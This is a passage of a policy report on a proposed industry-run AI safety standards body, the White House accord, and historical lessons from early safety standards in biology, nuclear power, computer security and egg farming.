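The three labs were already discussing a standards body when Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later and said the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies now planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

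The labs had first wanted a body under federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a fuller account that summarizes the September report in Chinese, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the government's plan. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more.

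The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). By 李's account, its planned work has four parts:

- It would support tests by outside organisations before a model's deployment.
- It would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out how labs should carry out voluntary promises they have already made.
- It would certify independent auditors.

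Each lab now decides for itself what the vague terms in its promises mean. The third item, a common interpretation, would make it harder for a lab to announce a strict-sounding promise and apply it loosely, but it would not stop the lab from withdrawing the promise.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted SAFA to supplement its work. Unless SAFA and CAISI divide the testing clearly, a lab could face duplicate tests, or each body could assume the other had tested for a danger.

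The group had not yet approached everyone it was considering. The possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Another was Sriram Krishnan, who as a White House adviser had said "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. She would bring experience that few people have, but METR evaluates labs, so it might need a certificate from SAFA. SAFA would have to keep her out of the decision on whether to certify METR.

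SAFA had no confirmed launch by early December 2026. Only a news aggregator reported, in October, that it had formally launched, and no announcement by the three companies has confirmed this. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article dated 2 December, reviews the labs' calls for limits since September and finds no new laws and "no real enforcement". It mentions the White House accord but no new standards body. The companies still had until early 2027 to meet their own target, but Hassabis had wanted his version working before the end of 2026.

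### The White House accord

Meanwhile, on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

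The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding". That leaves only the pressure Karnofsky described in 2023, that breaking a public promise would embarrass a company. The president's involvement might increase that embarrassment, or remove it if he loses interest.

The accord's main strength is its membership, which includes Meta, which would probably be outside SAFA at first, and Nvidia, which supplies the industry's chips. But an external auditor's usefulness is limited by its access and the requirements it checks. If a company chooses its auditor, pays it and defines the job, a clean report may mean little. SAFA's certificates and common rules could help if the companies under the accord agreed to use them.

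### What stands behind FINRA and INPO

The labs based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. In July, when federal backing still looked likely, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that design choices would determine whether an AI version worked. Another useful comparison is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators created in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island.

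| | FINRA | INPO | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member firms, mostly through fees | Nuclear operators, through dues | Mostly the labs | Not announced |
| Who has to take part | Nearly every firm that sells securities to the US public | Every US operator belongs, and their shared insurer requires it | Nobody at first; later, anyone deploying a frontier model in the US | Nobody |
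| Who governs | A board on which public members outnumber industry members | Mostly executives of member companies | A board with an independent majority | Undecided |
| Strongest penalty | Exclusion from the business | A bad rating, which other chief executives see and which can raise insurance costs | At first none; later, exclusion from the US market | Not announced |
| Government body behind it | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Some form of federal oversight | None |

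FINRA is private, but much of its power comes from the law. A brokerage firm that dislikes its rules can't normally leave and keep selling to the public. FINRA can fine firms, suspend people and bar them from the industry. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its penalties, which gives firms some protection from unfair treatment and the public some protection from a lax regulator.

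FINRA's record is mixed. It and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his fraud, which ran through an investment advisory business outside FINRA's authority. An AI standards body that reviewed only models about to go on sale could similarly miss problems in models that labs use internally. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of these were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA publishes much of this information, which is valuable, but its penalties evidently leave many offenders in business.

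INPO has less formal power. Teams that include staff from other operators visit each plant about every two years and give it a confidential rating. The chief executives meet and learn how their plants compare. Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that this pressure worked because, after Three Mile Island, operators believed an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Each therefore had a selfish interest in the others' safety.

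Unplanned shutdowns of American reactors fell from several a year for a typical plant around 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators had a financial motive because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither INPO nor the government had caught in time.

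Peer pressure also needed government help in the case Rees examines most closely. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the top executives left.

A safety failure at one AI lab can harm the others to some extent. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. But the labs compete for the same customers and researchers, whereas most nuclear operators in INPO's early years were regional monopolies that lost little by showing a neighbour how they ran a plant. A lab's bad confidential rating would be valuable to a rival, and the lab would have good reason to restrict what visiting experts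 from other labs could see.

SAFA resembles FINRA in its planned rules and its certification of auditors, and INPO in its reliance on the industry's own expertise. Judging from public accounts, it lacks the main source of pressure behind each: a legal duty to join, an insurer that demands membership, or a regulator that can close the business. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, making a similar point about Hassabis's voluntary stage. He said voluntary compliance produces "only a suggestion, not a standard", and that international standards for banks and against money laundering worked because breaking them had real consequences.

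Wheeler's objection is strongest for rules that are expensive to follow, which labs are tempted to break even if their rivals comply. The threat of expulsion from SAFA would deter them only if customers, insurers or governments treated non-members worse. For rules that are inexpensive to follow, such as a common format for incident reports, a body with good auditors could provide enough assurance without fines.

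Some outside pressure could develop without a federal agency. Large customers could refuse to buy from labs that SAFA's auditors had not approved. Tam's *United States* reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Such laws could create demand for certified auditors. The labs could also sign contracts that set penalties, although an agreement to hold back products would raise the antitrust problem. Journal du Net's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google DeepMind travaillent à la création d'un organe* (2026) reported that the body itself might need a law to avoid competition problems.

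### Who would write the rules, and for whom?

Companies that write their own rules have an incentive to require only what they already do. A standard based on current practice can still be useful, because it makes it easier to see when a lab backslides and gives labs with weaker practices a standard to meet. But it would not require the leading labs to improve. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares.

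The independent board majority that Hassabis proposed would help if its members controlled the budget and had access to the models. If the labs could cut the body's funding after an unwelcome decision, the majority would have little real independence. A compulsory fee set several years ahead would be safer than annual contributions.

The labs' best reply is that they have the expertise and could act quickly, since a private body can change an outdated test without waiting for Congress. That speed is still unproven, though. The labs founded the Forum in 2023, and three years later they were still deciding what a body with more authority should do.

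Smaller companies worry more about being shut out. In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails, and that the dispute was about who writes them and whose interests they protect. Cohere's signing of the Paris call for AI safety and security in November supports his claim to accept guardrails. The signatories, which included Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but not Google, agreed to permit some independent testing and to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments had also backed the call, but that nobody had made clear how it would be enforced.

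David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes the same complaint on economic grounds. He argues that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large lab can absorb and a small one can't. He was criticising Amodei's proposals for legislation, but the argument also applies to a private body. With invented numbers, a $10 million audit would take 0.02% of a lab's revenue if it brings in $50 billion a year, and 10% if it brings in $100 million.

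The exemption for start-ups in Hassabis's proposal would remove much of this burden. It would also cause disputes over the definition of a frontier model, because whoever sets it decides which companies pay. 李 reports that SAFA would write the benchmarks for this itself, and that some in the industry feared it would make it hard for competitors, especially open-source developers, to take part in setting standards. A threshold based on tested capability would be fairer than one based on company size. It would cover a small company with a very dangerous model, which could reasonably ask larger companies to subsidise its audit.

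### Meta's position

Meta is the largest American developer that seems likely to start outside SAFA. Zuckerberg's opposition helped stall the federal plan, according to 李. In September he also implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He argues that a company can hold back a model on its own. That is true, and the delay is some evidence for it, but a company that decides alone can also decide not to wait, and its competitors can't plan around a decision they don't know about.

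Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House accord, but it had not signed the Paris call when BetaKit reported on it, and in 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice. The company appears more willing to exchange information and make broad promises than to accept rules that others write, although four cases are only weak evidence of a pattern.

Meta may also be absent from SAFA because its models were not expected to qualify at first. The working group had not settled what counts as a frontier model, and 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected in the first round of assessments but could come under the standards later if their models crossed the threshold. A private body can't impose its standards on a company that never joined. Rules that lose SAFA's members little business could survive without Meta. But if a rule delayed the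 members' best models for months, Meta would have time to take their customers, and they would be tempted to drop the rule.

### Would a private body delay public law?

Wheeler also warned that a process limited to the companies gives governments "cover to appear to be doing something". Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum similarly criticised SAFA, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new organisation. The White House's reported instruction to the labs fits this concern, because it gave officials a reason to wait. But the labs are very unlikely to have displaced a federal law that was about to pass, since they turned to a private body after the government's own plan had stalled.

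Legislation became more likely during the autumn, which The Business Times attributes to Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern about AI. Tam notes that several bipartisan bills would require independent audits, incident reports or tests before deployment. None had passed by late November.

Amodei now wants a law as well. In a passage thezvi quotes, he says "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". thezvi agrees, but doubts that required tests and risk reports would be effective, because a company that wanted to game them probably could. A standards body with experienced auditors might notice the gaming sooner than a legislature would, but it would still need the power to act on it.

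Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring large developers to join a private body and having a federal agency supervise it, as it did for brokers. The agency would need to stay closely involved. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA, the private body for brokers, probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business and a private body can't make that decision final on its own. A private AI body with the power to keep a model off the American market would probably face the same legal challenge.

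## What happened to safety standards written early in other industries?

FINRA and INPO appeared after their industries had existed for decades. A standard for frontier AI has to come earlier, sometimes before anyone knows how to meet it. To find out how such standards had fared elsewhere, Karnofsky (2023), in *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*, offered at least $75 an hour, normally for up to 50 hours, for case studies of standards that companies follow for the public's benefit. Among other things, he wanted to know whether early voluntary standards had influenced later regulation.

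### Karnofsky's collection

Karnofsky preferred standards with high stakes, complicated risk assessments and thorough audits. He was less interested in standards that make products work together, because companies profit from those anyway. He also asked for stories of failure, such as that of the bond rating agencies, which had misjudged how likely borrowers were to repay.

Karnofsky published the results a year later in *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (2024), which links to the studies he had permission to share out of the "several dozen" he found informative. The public list has about 40 entries, on subjects including drug trials, bank capital, doping in boxing and the precautions NASA took in case Apollo 11 brought back life from the moon. He had hoped to publish his reflections on them too, but they were taking so long that he released the links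 alone, without his answer to the question about regulation.

The studies can't show how often standards succeed, either. Karnofsky asked mainly about widely adopted standards, and even the bond ratings failed only after investors had come to rely on them. A standard that nobody adopted leaves few documents and few people to interview. If 30 of the 40 studies described a standard that later became law, the chance of a new standard becoming law could still be far below 75%.

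Individual cases can still show how a standard came to be used or ignored. The collection covers only one of the four cases below, reactor risk analysis. Karnofsky wrote a short study of farm animal welfare himself, and historians and participants have written about the other two.

### Biologists regulate their own experiments

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a monkey virus, which can cause tumours in rodents, to DNA from another source. Colleagues worried about what would happen if such DNA got into bacteria that live in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers to hold off on the most worrying experiments. The following February about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume the experiments and on what terms.

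People often cite the Asilomar Conference as proof that scientists can deal with a danger before it arrives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, commissioned a history to check whether that was true (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). The resulting 67-page study, Grace (2015), *The Asilomar Conference*, also covers how easy it was for scientists to delay their research and how concrete the problem was when they first became concerned.

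The people who drafted the rules ran the laboratories that would have to follow them. They knew which experiments their colleagues were planning and what precautions an ordinary laboratory could manage, but they also had a conflict of interest. According to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, Berg noticed that participants acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own. One scientist warned that doing nothing would bring a public backlash and perhaps legislation, and lawyers at the meeting explained that an injured laboratory worker could sue.

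The participants agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each type of experiment. Some precautions were physical, ranging from normal good practice to a sealed laboratory with filtered air. Others were biological, with scientists using bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. No suitable strain existed yet, so the biologists, too, had made a rule that depended on a safeguard somebody still had to invent. Roy Curtiss's group in Alabama needed more than a year to make such a strain, and it was difficult to grow.

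The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned the Asilomar conference's agreement on recombinant DNA into detailed guidelines. Its advisory committee circulated a draft in July 1975, and nearly 50 biologists signed a letter complaining that it weakened the Asilomar standards. NIH issued a stricter version in the summer of 1976, less than 18 months after the conference. Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director when it issued the guidelines, recalls Asilomar as both exciting and confusing in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991).

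NIH made the guidelines a condition of its grants, which few university laboratories could do without. When Martin Cline of the University of California tried an unapproved gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980, he lost federal funding. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though several followed them voluntarily.

As early as February 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the NIH guidelines compulsory by local law for everyone working there, with some additions. Britain required laboratories to notify the authorities of such experiments from 1978. Congress considered more than a dozen bills but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them and partly because the guidelines already seemed to be working. The early standard therefore probably reduced demand for a national law in the United States.

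*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) uses the history of these guidelines to argue that scientists can regulate themselves. That seems right about drafting the guidelines, but a government agency that could withhold funding enforced them. Berg called the guidelines "remarkably effective", and no serious accident from recombinant DNA is known. But later experiments suggested that the danger had been much smaller than people feared, so a much looser standard might have had an equally good safety record. NIH began to relax the rules in 1978.

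The organisers had also kept the agenda narrow, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. This made agreement possible in three and a half days, but left those topics for others to deal with. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reposts an argument that the meeting succeeded only because its agenda was narrow, and that a group dominated by scientists is too self-interested and unrepresentative to settle the wider questions.

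### The reactor study that nearly disappeared

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was research, not yet a standard. It estimated the likelihood of a serious accident at an American nuclear power plant and the harm it would do. Its sponsor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and wanted to persuade the public that accidents were very unlikely.

The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a March 1972 meeting between Norman Rasmussen, the MIT professor whom the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had recruited to lead the study, and Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser. The proposal persuaded Hanauer, but he was uneasy about attempting the study before anyone really knew how.

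Rasmussen's team broke each accident into a chain of failures and estimated the probability of each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an important pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation. The main cooling system fails to start once in every 100 times it is needed, and so does the backup. If the two systems fail independently, a break with no cooling happens once in 1,000 × 100 × 100 = 10 million reactor-years. But if both systems share a power supply that fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, a break with no cooling happens about once in 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million reactor-years, or about ten times as often.

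The method is therefore good at finding hidden weaknesses, even if the final probability is unreliable. The probability's accuracy depends on the data and on whether the team thought of every important chain of events. No commercial reactor had yet had a meltdown of the kind the team was studying, but staff at two working plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, gave the team detailed information.

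The executive summary presented the very low probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. Critics attacked it, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, appointed a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts that the committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's "soothing tones". The NRC disowned the summary in January 1979 and told its staff to use the method cautiously, and a senior official later remembered a "chilling effect".

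Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. According to another account from the American Nuclear Society, this had in practice become the accident that designers planned for. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified small leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Official inquiries then called for more risk analysis, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and inspections.

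Binding rules took longer. In 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to cope with a total loss of alternating-current power, a danger the 1975 study had helped bring to its attention. The same year it asked every plant operator to look for weaknesses specific to its plant, and most used the study's general method. The commission did not adopt a general policy on the method, by then called probabilistic risk assessment, until 1995. The policy encouraged its use in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, to supplement older rules such as requirements for backup systems.

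The accident brought the method back, and its usefulness to nuclear companies helped it spread. Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) explains that utilities complained in the 1990s that prescriptive rules distracted them from significant safety problems, and that Congress pressed the NRC to give them more latitude. In 2000, 25 years after the study, the NRC introduced its first comprehensive oversight system based on risk and performance. A plant could now argue for relief from a burdensome requirement by showing that the requirement hardly affected its risk.

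Some important risks are hard to put into such an analysis. An analyst can assign a probability to one operator's mistake, but it is much harder to assign one to a management that tolerates operators sleeping in the control room, as at Peach Bottom. That plant is on the cover of *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), an NRC history named after the study's report number. *Book Review*, a LessWrong post about a history of risk assessment, calls the development of the field arduous and often controversial.

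It can also be hard to establish who influenced the study itself. In a comment on the NRC's history, a British engineer says he drew the same kind of accident diagram in August 1968. He is certain that Rasmussen's team had his paper because an appendix to the study misquotes it. When he asked the NRC whether his work had been an influence, it replied politely but did not settle the question.

### The Orange Book and its empty top shelf

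In August 1983 the US Defense Department published criteria for grading the security of computer systems, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover. Of the four cases, it is the closest to the graded levels that Anthropic and RAND use for AI. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Steven Lipner helped review drafts of the standard and later worked on a high-security system for the computer maker Digital Equipment.

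Once several people could use one military computer at the same time, a user without a security clearance might be able to read secret files. Researchers spent the 1970s on designs to prevent this. By the end of the decade the Defense Department had given up on ordering special systems and wanted to grade commercial products, so that officials could buy the ones they needed and manufacturers would compete to improve.

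The table shows a simplified version of the classes and the number of evaluations completed in each from 1984 to 1998, summed from Lipner's yearly figures.

| Class | What it required | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for products that met no higher class | – |
| C1 | Users can control who reads their files | 1 |
| C2 | Finer control over access, and a log of what each user does | 32 |
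| B1 | Labels such as "secret", with rules that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | A structured design, and a search for hidden ways to leak data | 6 |
| B3 | A security core simple enough to analyse and test thoroughly | 5 |
| A1 | Formal, mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

The lower TCSEC classes mostly concerned features. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, recalls from his own experience with the criteria that from B2 upwards a manufacturer needed increasingly strong evidence that the features worked. The plan was for companies to start at C2, move on to B1 and then do the "real work" at B2 and above. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations reached those upper classes, and several were repeats for new versions of the same product.

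Sheila Brand was the main author, and most of the other contributors came from the government or its research contractors. One worked for a computer manufacturer, and manufacturers had discussed the ideas with officials for years. The drafters therefore knew a great deal about security technology, but they knew less about the market. A 1972 report that set much of the research agenda had hardly mentioned commercial computer companies. It was written on the assumption that the government would specify a secure system and suppliers would build it.

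Even the companies that had taken part misjudged what the text required. A 1982 draft listed IBM's security product RACF as an example of C2, but in 1984 evaluators rated it only C1. RACF apparently didn't guarantee that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this control would slow the system too much, but a competing product had it and got C2.

The final version left out the draft's examples, so evaluators had to interpret phrases such as "named objects" without them. The people applying these phrases often did not share the writers' years of common experience. In an online forum where both sides argued about the criteria, one evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also began to demand design documents that the text did not clearly require for C2 and B1. Companies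 hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but were of no use to the companies' own programmers.

Customers had little interest in the higher classes. Private companies didn't want labels that users could not override. Even the Navy found in an experiment that a message system built on the official security model was almost unusable. The exceptions that made it usable weakened the mathematical guarantee. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 for lack of a market. IBM built a B2 system for personal computers and then gave it away to a security consultancy.

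The government did create demand for C2. A 1987 policy required agencies to use C2 systems for national security information, and officials promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Evaluations rose sharply, reaching 17 in 1994. In Lipner's account, the policy was the only law-like requirement that followed the Orange Book, and it came four years after publication. It applied to government agencies, but other customers got the same features because manufacturers usually had their standard products evaluated.

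Lipner thinks the Orange Book probably did more harm than good, because it diverted researchers and companies into features that few people wanted. C2's features are common today, but he isn't sure the Orange Book is the reason. The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book from 1999. Products that passed Common Criteria evaluations proved no harder to attack than others, and in 2014 the American branch of the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

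Schneier (2001), in *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, called a comprehensive security standard an elusive goal. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, judges sixty years of security standards and testing "at best a partial success", but acknowledges that nobody has found a better answer.

Anthropic's decision to leave ASL-4 mostly undefined looks more sensible given this history. The Orange Book defined its top classes in detail, but hardly anyone bought the products it described. However, leaving a level undefined also means that nobody can start working to meet its requirements.

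### How much room does a hen get?

Farm animal welfare has no single authoritative standard. Some mostly codify what an industry already does, and nearly every producer can join. Others are maintained by independent animal welfare groups, and are stricter and have fewer participants. Karnofsky learned about these standards from Lewis Bollard, who was then in charge of farm animal welfare at Open Philanthropy.

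American egg standards illustrate the difference. Around 2000 the United Egg Producers, the industry's main association, asked a panel of scientists for advice and wrote guidelines for hens in cages. A typical hen then had about 50 square inches of space. The guidelines raised the minimum to 67, which is less than the area of a sheet of letter paper. The producers of most American eggs signed up. Certified Humane, a standard that a separate nonprofit launched in 2003, forbids cages and covers far fewer hens.

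The industry's guidelines drew on detailed knowledge of farming practice, set a minimum that producers could afford, and phased it in over several years. They were very widely adopted. They improved conditions a little for a very large number of birds, but they also gave the cage system an official seal. The first seal read "Animal Care Certified", and the association changed the wording in 2005 after animal advocates complained that it misled shoppers.

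Karnofsky concluded from cases like this that a standard's original level of strictness tends to persist, because the people revising it usually want to keep roughly the participants they already have. The egg producers, for example, kept 67 square inches as the minimum in conventional cages and wrote separate guidelines for farms without cages. Someone else can still publish a stricter standard, but the people who maintain a weak one may never raise it much.

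A strict first draft can also become weaker, as Anthropic's RSP did in the 2026 rewrite. The effect Karnofsky describes keeps a standard near the level its participants can accept, so one that starts above that level may not stay there.

Activists changed what participants would accept. Bollard gave much of the credit for a wave of corporate promises to pressure from activists, including protesters who take no part in writing standards. In 2015, McDonald's promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens in the United States within ten years, and many other large buyers made similar promises over the next year. The share of American hens that were cage-free rose from about 6% at the time to around 40% by 2024. The buyers could force changes on farmers that the farmers' own association had not required.

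A company that breaks such a promise can be caught even without a formal audit. Karnofsky points out that an undercover investigator or an employee may expose it, and that a false claim about welfare can amount to fraud against customers or investors.

Standards for the treatment of farm animals later became law in some places. In notes of a 2013 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, an interviewee contrasts European countries, where laws banned narrow crates for pigs and set minimum cage sizes for hens, with the United States, where a national egg bill had failed. The Humane Society and the egg producers had both supported the bill, but pork and beef producers opposed it because they feared that similar rules for their own animals would come next.

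Activists had more success with state ballots, one of the methods Bollard surveys in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Lewis Bollard* (2017). Californians voted in 2008 to require that hens have room to turn around and spread their wings. In 2018 they voted to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens. The new law set the space each bird must have by reference to the United Egg Producers' 2017 guidelines for cage-free farms. Activists and voters thus made part of the industry's voluntary standard compulsory.

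### What separates the cases?

| Case | First version | Who could insist on it | What created the demand | Binding rules that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1975 | NIH, through grants | Scientists' worries, and fear of legislation | A city ordinance after 2 years; no national statute |
| Reactor risk analysis | 1975 | NRC, through licences | The accident at Three Mile Island | Particular rules after about 13 years; a general (non-binding) policy after 20 |
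| Orange Book | 1983 | Government agencies, as buyers | Secret files on shared computers | C2 for some government systems after 4 years; nothing for private buyers |
| US egg guidelines | About 2000 | Supermarkets and restaurants | Activists | State law after 8 years; a law citing the industry's text after 18 |

Involving practitioners helped the biologists write rules that laboratories could follow within months, and gave the reactor study essential plant data. But manufacturers also took part in the discussions before the Orange Book and were still surprised by it. The egg producers wrote their own guidelines, which were feasible but not very protective. Practitioners can tell an author what is possible, but they may not know what customers will pay for or how someone who wasn't involved will read the text five years later.

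Having someone who can insist on compliance seems to matter more. NIH could withhold grants, the NRC could withhold licences, and McDonald's could switch egg suppliers. The Orange Book succeeded commercially only at the level that government buyers demanded. Formal power to enforce a standard is not enough if the penalty is small. Card companies require shops to meet a data security standard, but *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) reports that only 32.4% of organisations fully complied in 2022, and that the standard's sanctions are orders of magnitude smaller than those under the data security laws used for comparison.

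RAND reached a similar conclusion from nuclear, chemical and health care rules. It lists four requirements for a working compliance system: capable leadership and institutions, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Early standards research mostly supplies the security requirements. Someone else has to build the other three, which usually cost more than writing a document.

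An accident can create demand almost immediately, as Three Mile Island did. The collapse of the German bank Herstatt in 1974 similarly led central bankers to set up the Basel Committee, which writes international bank rules, though they took until 1988 to agree on how much capital a bank must hold. Banking regulators in more than 100 jurisdictions have since adopted versions of the committee's standards. An accident helps early research most if the research describes a similar one. If Three Mile Island had begun with a very large pipe breaking, Rasmussen's study would have seemed much less prescient.

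Demand for safety standards can arise without an accident. The biologists adopted theirs because they were already partly convinced of the danger and feared that politicians would regulate them. AI companies have faced both pressures since 2023, but they have far more money at stake than a university laboratory had in 1975.

Mueller (2026) is more optimistic about private standards, arguing from the history of digital technology that voluntary standards written through an open process are the most promising "second-best" way to govern AI when ideal regulation is out of reach. Many digital standards did spread without a regulator, but a company that ignores an email standard can't exchange messages with anyone, so it has a selfish reason to comply. Karnofsky had set such standards aside for this reason. The Orange Book, a digital standard that lacked this incentive, is a better guide to rules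 that mainly protect other people.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most obvious difference between nuclear power and AI is pace. American utilities ran the same reactors for decades, so the NRC could spend 20 years working out how to use risk analysis and still apply it to most of the original plants. AI labs replace their models within months, so a standard for today's models would be useless if it took 20 years to develop. A rule about how to argue that a system is safe might last longer than a rule about any particular test.

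The technology that AI rules cover is also less settled. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) lists the lack of agreed definitions and the rapidly growing number of uses among the difficulties for AI standards. An inspector can measure a cage in a few minutes, but labs have no such direct test for weapons advice, and they can't assume a model will behave the same way outside a test.

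Asilomar's participants started with strict rules and could relax them because experience proved reassuring. They were also pausing only a few kinds of experiment for a matter of months, with no products on sale and little foreign competition. If experience with AI is alarming, labs will have to tighten their rules while customers already depend on their models and rivals sell similar ones. None of the four industries had to do that as quickly as AI may require.

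## Did early standards research shape the labs' own safety policies?

It is easier to trace what influenced the AI labs' policies than what influenced Rasmussen's reactor study, because the documents are only a few years old and several of the people behind them have said where the ideas came from. Labs have widely adopted conditional commitments and begun to adopt safety cases, but have avoided numerical limits on acceptable risk.

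### What would count as influence?

Five kinds of evidence can suggest that research shaped a policy, and each can mislead.

| Evidence | What it looks like | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Order in time | The research came out before the policy | Drafts circulate before anyone publishes them |
| Shared wording | The policy uses an unusual term or structure from the research | Both may have copied an older source |
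| Citation | The policy names the research | A lab may cite work that changed nothing |
| Testimony | Someone who drafted the policy explains where an idea came from | Drafters forget, or give friends too much credit |
| A likely difference | Labs with no contact with the research wrote something else | Those labs may differ in other ways too |

The last kind matters most, because a lab can cite research that didn't change what it did. It is also the hardest to find. Publication dates are the least reliable evidence. For example, Anthropic said in its first RSP that it had developed its security measures in consultation with the people who wrote a RAND report published the following year. Anyone going by dates alone would conclude that RAND had no influence on those measures.

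### Where conditional commitments came from

The idea of responsible scaling policies reached Anthropic through conversation before METR published its proposal for them. Anthropic published its RSP on 19 September 2023, a week before METR, then called ARC Evals, released *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). But Anthropic credited ARC Evals in its announcement with originating the broader framework "which inspired our approach", and METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties about such policies.

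METR thought a good policy should answer five questions:

- Limits: which observations would show that it is, or might well be, unsafe to keep building more capable models?
- Protections: which current safeguards are necessary to contain a catastrophe?
- Evaluation: how will the lab catch early signs that a model is nearing the limits?
- Response: will the lab pause if a model passes a limit and the safeguards can't improve quickly?
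- Accountability: how can outsiders check that the lab is doing what it promised, and criticise changes to the policy?

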